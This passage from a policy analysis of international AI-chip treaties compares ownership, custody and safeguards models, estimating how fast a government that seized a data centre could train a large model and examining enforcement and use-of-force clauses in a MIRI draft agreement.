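| Custody, chips go back only to owners in member countries | The agency ships the chips abroad | The firm owns chips it can't reach | However long it takes to get new ones |
| Ownership, with a right of removal | The international body ships or sells its chips | The host has an empty building | However long it takes to get new ones |
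| MIRI agreement | The firm ships the chips abroad or destroys them | The host has only sets of 16 or fewer | 2 years on one set; about a week on a hundred sets together |

In both of the first two rows, an agency that has held the keys for years, at some expense and against the owner's wishes, gains nothing from it at exit if the return clause is generous. The IAEA's Statute requires the IAEA to return plutonium "promptly" on request, and a similar clause for chips would be a bad idea. The custody in the third row is safer, but it is a kind of confiscation, and the firm will ask for compensation, as it would under the MIRI agreement.

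Ownership and the stricter form of custody have an advantage over the MIRI agreement because the agency's own staff must remove the chips. They have no reason to delay and already have the keys. Under the MIRI agreement, the departing government has to make its own firms remove the chips. But the agency's staff still need a working airport, customs clearance and an open road, all of which the host controls.

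They also need a legal right to be in the country. If that right comes only from the main treaty, it ends the day the host withdraws, and the agency has no legal standing there to remove any remaining chips. The agency should therefore have a separate agreement with each host, as the IAEA has with Kazakhstan for its uranium bank, and it should remain in force until the last chips have left.

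## Providing for seizure

An agreement with the host gives the agency's staff a legal right to be in the building, but it won't keep them there if the host sends soldiers. The 1946 board thought a government might do this and that nobody could physically prevent it. It intended its plan to leave other countries able to cope afterwards.

### The reasoning of 1946

According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the Atomic Development Authority could not defend a plant against the host country's army. The United Nations might post guards, but they would be "little more than a token".

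The board's main protection against seizure was to spread plants and stockpiles among countries, under a plan written into the Authority's charter. If a government seized everything on its own soil, its rivals would have similar plants on theirs. Strategic considerations would determine which countries got the dangerous plants, and each host could then choose a site that suited its need for electricity.

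The same plan would limit the damage if the Authority collapsed. A chip treaty needs a rule for that case too, because if the body ran out of money or members, its chips would end up with whichever countries they were in.

The board also wanted each plant to contain as little worth seizing as possible. Engineers would choose the least dangerous designs, and the Authority would keep its stocks small and, where possible, denatured or too dilute for bombs.

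The board thought that, with these precautions, a seizure would bring no immediate military advantage and would be "an instantaneous dramatic danger signal". The seizing country would need "a year or more" to make enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war, and other governments could use that time to defend themselves. The board thought the signal had to be simple and vivid because of its effect on public opinion.

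The board's members acknowledged that the situation in 1946 failed their own test. The existing plants were all in the United States, so other countries had to trust American intentions or start secret programmes of their own.

### When the host sends the foreign staff home

Almost sixty years later, the IAEA expert report *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005) described the same danger at fuel plants that several countries run together. The host country could expel the foreign staff, leave the NPT and operate the plant alone.

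The experts thought a multinational staff might be an obstacle to this. They were more confident about Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium. They thought a joint plant could make it extremely difficult for one country to break out, given close oversight of technology and staffing and the right division of expertise among the partners.

Eurodif, a second joint company, enriched uranium only in France and sent the product to its partners. France already had nuclear weapons, so it had little to gain by seizing the plant.

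A chip treaty could copy either arrangement. An agency could recruit its network engineers from one country and its software engineers from another, and avoid hiring many from the host. This would probably work best in a small host country with few experts of its own. If the host were the United States or China, it could quickly replace the missing staff.

Copying Eurodif would mean putting the chips in the country that already has most of them, since that country would gain least from seizing more. But the partners would then depend on the host's goodwill. Iran took an indirect stake of about a tenth in Eurodif in the 1970s and lent it about a billion dollars, but France, the host, withheld Iran's enriched uranium without using force, and Iran never received any.

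### How much warning a seizure would give

A host that seized a data centre could complete a training run in:

time = FLOP ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation)

For 100,000 H100s at 8-bit precision and 50 per cent utilisation, the bottom half of the formula is:

100,000 × (1.979 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 ≈ 9.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore take 2.8 hours, and one of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly what outsiders estimate for the largest runs of 2025, would take 58 days.

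| H100s seized | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 1.6 years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 58 days |
| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 6 days |

The middle column is less alarming than it looks, because 58 days is the warning before one very large training run, which may not be a dangerous one. Scher and colleagues set their limit at 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect AI trained below that level with present methods not to be dangerous, but they add that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. The warning before a dangerous run may therefore be longer or shorter than 58 days.

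The calculation also assumes that the host has its code and data ready, that every chip works on the same job from the first hour, and that the first attempt succeeds, so the actual time could be longer.

Training with 16-bit numbers would double the time, and so would a new crew that reached only 25 per cent utilisation. Together they would lengthen the training from 58 days to nearly eight months.

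**Staff.** Large training runs often break down. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. Experienced engineers have software that restarts the job automatically, but soldiers might lose weeks to these failures if they sent the engineers home.

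An embargo on spare parts would do little in the first two months, because most of the chips would outlast the run. It would matter more if the host meant to operate the site for years.

**Power.** The host controls the grid, but the site's large transformers can take a year or more to replace. If departing staff could disable them, the delay would be much longer than the training run.

**Locked chips.** If the chips needed a licence from several parties, they would stop when the current licence ran out.

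The last two depend on whether the agency's staff may disable the site. An international body that owns the chips can write that right into its host agreement, and it needs no one else's permission to damage the hardware. A custodian would be destroying somebody else's property, so a custody treaty has to authorise this in advance and provide for compensating the owner.

Stored models could also shorten the warning. A data centre that serves customers holds copies of the models they use, and a host that seized it could continue training one of those instead of training from scratch. The MIRI agreement sets a lower limit for this further training than for training from scratch, at 10²³ FLOP, and 100,000 H100s would reach it in 17 minutes. Stored models are a data centre's closest equivalent to a stockpile of bomb-ready material. The agency should keep few of them on site, encrypt those, and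 hold the keys in another country.

Better training methods would also shorten it. If the computing needed for a given ability kept falling by a factor of three each year, a year later the host could match the 58-day run in 19 days. Even without better methods, 58 days is only about a sixth of the year that the 1946 board counted on.

### Whether the chips could be spread out

The board's other protection was to give each country's rivals something comparable to what that country could seize. If Epoch AI's national shares of sales since 2022 apply to the whole stock of AI chips in January 2026, about 10.8 million H100-equivalents were in the United States, 1.5 million in China and 2.7 million elsewhere. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain.

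If an international body took ownership of all these chips but left them where they are, the United States could seize the ones on its territory and would then have more than two and a half times as many as the rest of the world combined. Every other country would be in the position that the board described in 1946.

Spreading the chips evenly among hosts would be slow but physically possible. If ten hosts were to have 1.5 million H100-equivalents each, the United States would have to give up about 9.3 million of its 10.8 million. It could do this without shipping any existing chips if a fifth of its current stock wore out each year and every replacement went to another host. The American share would then fall to a tenth of the total in a little over four years.

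Each of the other hosts would need enough electricity to run the chips, though. At the 2 kilowatts per chip assumed for the running example, 1.5 million chips would draw 3 gigawatts, about the output of three large nuclear reactors. Newer chips need less power for the same computing, but few countries have that much to spare.

Persuading the United States would be harder still. To protect others from American power, it would have to stop adding chips at home for four years while they built up theirs.

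Even then, equal shares would not restore the long warning. A host with 1.5 million chips could finish the larger run in about four days if all of them could work together. For the run to take a full year, no host could have more than about 16,000 chips. Housing the January stock would then require over 900 host countries, and the United Nations has 193 members. If only 50 hosts each kept 16,000 chips, they would hold about 5 per cent of the world's chips.

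The board could have both balance and a long warning, because even a country that already had the plants needed time to make bombs. The drafter of an agreement on chips can get balance by dispersing them, but must get warning time by other means, mainly the locks, transformers and networking equipment that make a seized site hard to use.

Balance may also be worth less than it was in 1946. A country whose rival has seized a data centre can respond by seizing its own and training a model of similar size. That offers some reassurance to a government that mainly fears falling behind, but none to Scher and colleagues, who believe that superintelligence built by anyone, even once, could kill everybody. In their view, a second country in the race makes matters worse. Dispersal is therefore much less useful in a treaty that aims to prevent superintelligence altogether than in one that aims to keep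 any country from getting ahead.

### Which rule the host breaks

Host seizure is a different offence under each model, and the ownership model makes it the plainest.

Governments may normally expropriate foreign-owned property on their territory for a public purpose, provided they compensate the owner. A treaty can exempt an international organisation's property from this power. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations protects UN property from search, confiscation and expropriation, wherever it is and whoever holds it. The IAEA has a similar agreement with many of its members.

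The phrase "whoever holds it" would be useful for chips because it would protect those the body had leased to a firm. A host that seized them would be in the wrong even if it offered to pay for them and let the inspectors stay.

This immunity isn't automatic. In the United States, a 1945 statute protects the property of international organisations that the president designates, but the president can withdraw that protection. The Supreme Court held in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) that people can sue these organisations over commercial activities much as they can sue foreign governments, and renting out chips is a commercial activity. The treaty should therefore grant the immunity explicitly and specify that it covers leased chips and creditors' claims.

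Under the custody model, the host usually seizes chips that belong to one of its own companies, and international law gives a company little protection against its own government. The host's offence is therefore breaking the custody agreement. If the agency keeps the chips in its own building and the treaty makes that building inviolable, the host commits a second, more visible offence when its soldiers enter. A licence built into the chips lacks this advantage because the host can try to break the lock in a building that the agency never controlled.

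Seizure is least clearly an offence under the safeguards model. A host could nationalise the firm, put an army officer in charge of the data centre and let inspections continue, probably without breaking any rule. It would commit a breach only later, when it turned inspectors away, moved chips without notice or started a forbidden run. Other governments might lose their best chance to respond while they waited for a breach.

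### Does a clearer offence change the response?

Other governments could agree faster that something was wrong, but they would still have to decide what to do.

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the UN Security Council condemned it the same day and imposed sanctions four days later. The violation could hardly have been clearer, and many governments also cared about the oil. Even so, the coalition didn't attack until January 1991, five and a half months later. In that time, a host with 100,000 H100s could have completed nearly three runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

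The American embassy in Tehran is a less encouraging case. Iran had joined a treaty that makes embassies inviolable, and the International Court of Justice ruled against it within seven months of the seizure in November 1979. Iran ignored the ruling and held its American hostages for 444 days in total. The United States had no good way to enforce the treaty or the ruling.

So immunity probably adds less than the ownership model's supporters hope. It takes away the host's excuses, which matters most with governments that would otherwise cite the legal uncertainty as a reason to wait, but it does not deter a host that expects to win before anyone acts.

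A treaty can get most of the same clarity without changing who owns anything. Under Article II of the MIRI agreement, AI development that exceeds the training limits without authorisation counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended. A drafter could add a similar presumption for seizure by a host government. If the government took control of a declared facility without the agency's consent, or kept inspectors out for more than a few hours, that would count as preparing a forbidden run. Nationalising a data centre would then be a breach on the first day, even under the safeguards model.

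The response to a seizure also needs planning. The IAEA report called for procedures to be ready at four levels: the host's partners in the plant, the IAEA, the members of the NPT and the Security Council. It suggested that a joint plant's founding agreement should define a violation, name who rules on it and list what the partners may do themselves. For chips, the partners' measures could include cutting off licences and network connections within the hour, and the partners are the only one of the four groups likely to act within days.

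### Taking chips from a violator

Enforcement seizures would be simplest when a firm's own government wants to stop it. Police would take the chips under a warrant, and a court would decide whether the firm got them back. A treaty mainly has to ensure that every party has a law allowing this. The MIRI agreement requires parties to legislate penalties for forbidden research, but it has no matching clause on confiscating chips from a company that carries out a forbidden training run.

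Article XI of the agreement applies when the violator is a government. After the exchange of questions and answers, the accuser can take the matter to the Executive Council. If the council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, call for sanctions, recommend action under Article XII or "require relinquishment of AI hardware".

Scher and colleagues based the article on the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose executive council can recommend remedies and refer serious cases to the United Nations. An order to hand over property is considerably stronger than either measure. The article doesn't specify who receives the chips, whether the owner keeps title, whether anyone pays, or when the state can have them back. The order creates custody as a punishment if the chips go to an agency and the firm remains their owner, but it is confiscation if they go to another government for good.

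A state may also refuse to hand anything over. Article XII then allows any party to take what the agreement calls *protective actions* against members and non-members if there is credible evidence that a state or other actor is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. These actions can include cyber sabotage, seizing chip clusters, and military strikes to disable or destroy them. They must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, a party must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

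The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes the measures as escalating from sanctions to cyber operations to seizing or disabling hardware. A government can escalate quickly if it has to, because it alone decides whether the evidence is good enough. The Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards.

The agreement sets a five-day deadline for answering an accusation and a 24-hour deadline for admitting inspectors. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough for parties to wait for a ruling before they act. If the violator has 100,000 H100s and needs 58 days for the large run, the others would still have about seven weeks. If it has a million, the run could finish before the inspectors got in.

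### What consolidation does for each side

Seizing or disabling a data centre requires knowing where it is. Consolidation provides the address, the number of chips and, through the inspectors, a good idea of what is inside. Scher and colleagues count this as a benefit because consolidated chips are easier to watch and disable, and a government that expects to lose its chips has less reason to cheat. They think parties could probably shut down a data centre without much harm to people nearby, so their agreement doesn't require sites to be far from cities.

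This advantage is greatest for someone who wants to destroy chips. A missile can hit a large, well-mapped building, but removing 1,600 tonnes of servers from a hostile country would require an occupation. Scher and colleagues cite, among other precedents for Article XII, the Stuxnet computer worm, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Both attacks damaged equipment but removed none. "Enforcement seizure" against a state that resists will usually mean sabotage or bombing.

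Consolidation is even more helpful to a host that wants to seize the chips. A country might have 100 clusters of 1,000 H100s in universities and small companies. One cluster would take 16 years to complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To combine them, the government would have to raid 100 buildings, transport the servers and find somewhere to connect them, and some owners would hide their servers or tell a journalist. Once the treaty has moved all 100,000 chips into one data centre, the government needs only one raid and can complete the run in 58 days.

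A drafter can keep some of the benefit for enforcers while making seizure less useful to hosts. Slow connections between groups of chips would limit large training runs in normal times and would force a host to rewire the building before it could use all the chips together. Clusters from a small country could go to sites in several others. Chips can also be consolidated within each country, which limits the number of buildings to watch, and still be dispersed among countries, which limits what any single government can take.

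### Objections to Article XII

Article XII would let a powerful country attack a weaker one and call it enforcement. It would be even easier to allege a hidden training run than it was to allege in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, because a data centre looks the same from outside whatever it is running.

The low training limit makes this worse. Any unauthorised run above 10²⁴ FLOP counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a company that slightly exceeded the limit could give another state a legal argument for using force. Restraint would then depend heavily on how states interpreted "necessary and proportionate".

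Scher and colleagues provide several safeguards against abuse. The attacker must publish a statement of the attack's purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, although it may delay publication for security reasons. It must limit harm to civilians and essential services where practical, and it may not annex territory, change the regime or extract resources. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has ended, or once the other side has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the chips. If the council finds that the action was unnecessary or excessive, it can impose the same penalties as for any other violation.

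These are sensible rules, but the United States and China, the two countries most able to use force, could escape the review by vetoing any council finding against them. Either might also veto the certificate that would oblige it to stop. A drafter could fix this by removing the acting state's vote on its own case and by making every protective action lapse after 30 days unless the council renews it, as emergency changes to the training limits already do.

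The article also doesn't specify what happens to seized chips. The ban on extracting resources suggests that the seizing state may not keep them, but this isn't explicit. The state should have to switch the chips off, hand them to the agency within days and never use them itself. Otherwise a government could add to its computing power by enforcing the treaty, and any accusation it made would look like an attempt to get more chips.

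It is also unclear whether such attacks would be lawful. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but a training run bears little resemblance to the usual example of tanks massing at a border. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that was under IAEA safeguards and called it self-defence. The Security Council condemned the attack unanimously, with the United States voting in favour, and Iraq went on to expand its secret weapons programme. The parties to a chip treaty can consent to such attacks on themselves, but not on behalf of countries that never joined.

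The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. In Article XII, the parties promise not to treat measured protective actions as provocations and not to retaliate. A small country might keep that promise because it had no choice, but it is very hard to believe that China would keep it after American missiles hit a data centre near Shanghai, or that the United States would after a Chinese strike in Virginia. Both have nuclear weapons, and each would have only the other's word that the attack was limited.

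Scher and colleagues reply that countries will protect themselves whatever a treaty says, and that similar agreements leave the threat of force unstated. They hope that writing the threat into the treaty will strengthen deterrence and set limits that would otherwise not exist. They describe air strikes as a last resort that must be available because some leaders may wrongly think superintelligence would benefit them.

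That is a good argument for the limits but a weaker one for the promise not to retaliate, which protects an attacker with poor evidence as much as one with good evidence. The deterrent also depends on other countries believing it will work. They could rarely be sure of stopping the United States or China, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team itself warns that governments with their own chips may abandon the agreement and join the race if they aren't sure of stopping a violator.

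### Both kinds of seizure under each model

An international body that owns the chips has the best legal claim to recover them, but owning them doesn't give it the right to send troops into another country to retrieve them. In the table, "enforcement" assumes that the host government is either helping to act against a firm or is itself the violator.

| | Ownership model | Custody model | Safeguards model |
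|---|---|---|---|
| **Host seizure:** what the host does | Takes an international body's chips, perhaps from a tenant | Enters the agency's building, or breaks the locks on the chips | Takes over a domestic firm's data centre and excludes inspectors |
| **Host seizure:** the legal wrong | Taking property that is immune from expropriation | Breaking the custody agreement, and entering inviolable premises if the treaty makes them so | Breaching inspection duties; the taking itself may be lawful |
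| **Host seizure:** when others would know | At once if the body has staff on site; otherwise when the tenant reports it | At once if the agency has staff on site; later if it relies on locks | At once if the host expels inspectors; later if it lets them stay |
| **Host seizure:** time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 100,000 H100s | 58 days if they are running; longer if staff disable the site | The same for a running site; longer from storage or with locked chips | 58 days, and the firm's own engineers may stay on |
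| **Enforcement** against a firm | The body ends the lease | The agency stops releasing or running the chips | National police confiscate the chips |
| **Enforcement** against the host state | The body demands its property; others may have to use force | The agency withholds the chips it still controls; others may have to use force for the rest | The council orders the state to give up its chips; others may sabotage or bomb them |
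| **Enforcement:** what the treaty must settle | Whether the body may destroy its own chips | How long the agency may keep them, and who pays the owner | Who receives the chips, who pays, and who reviews the use of force |
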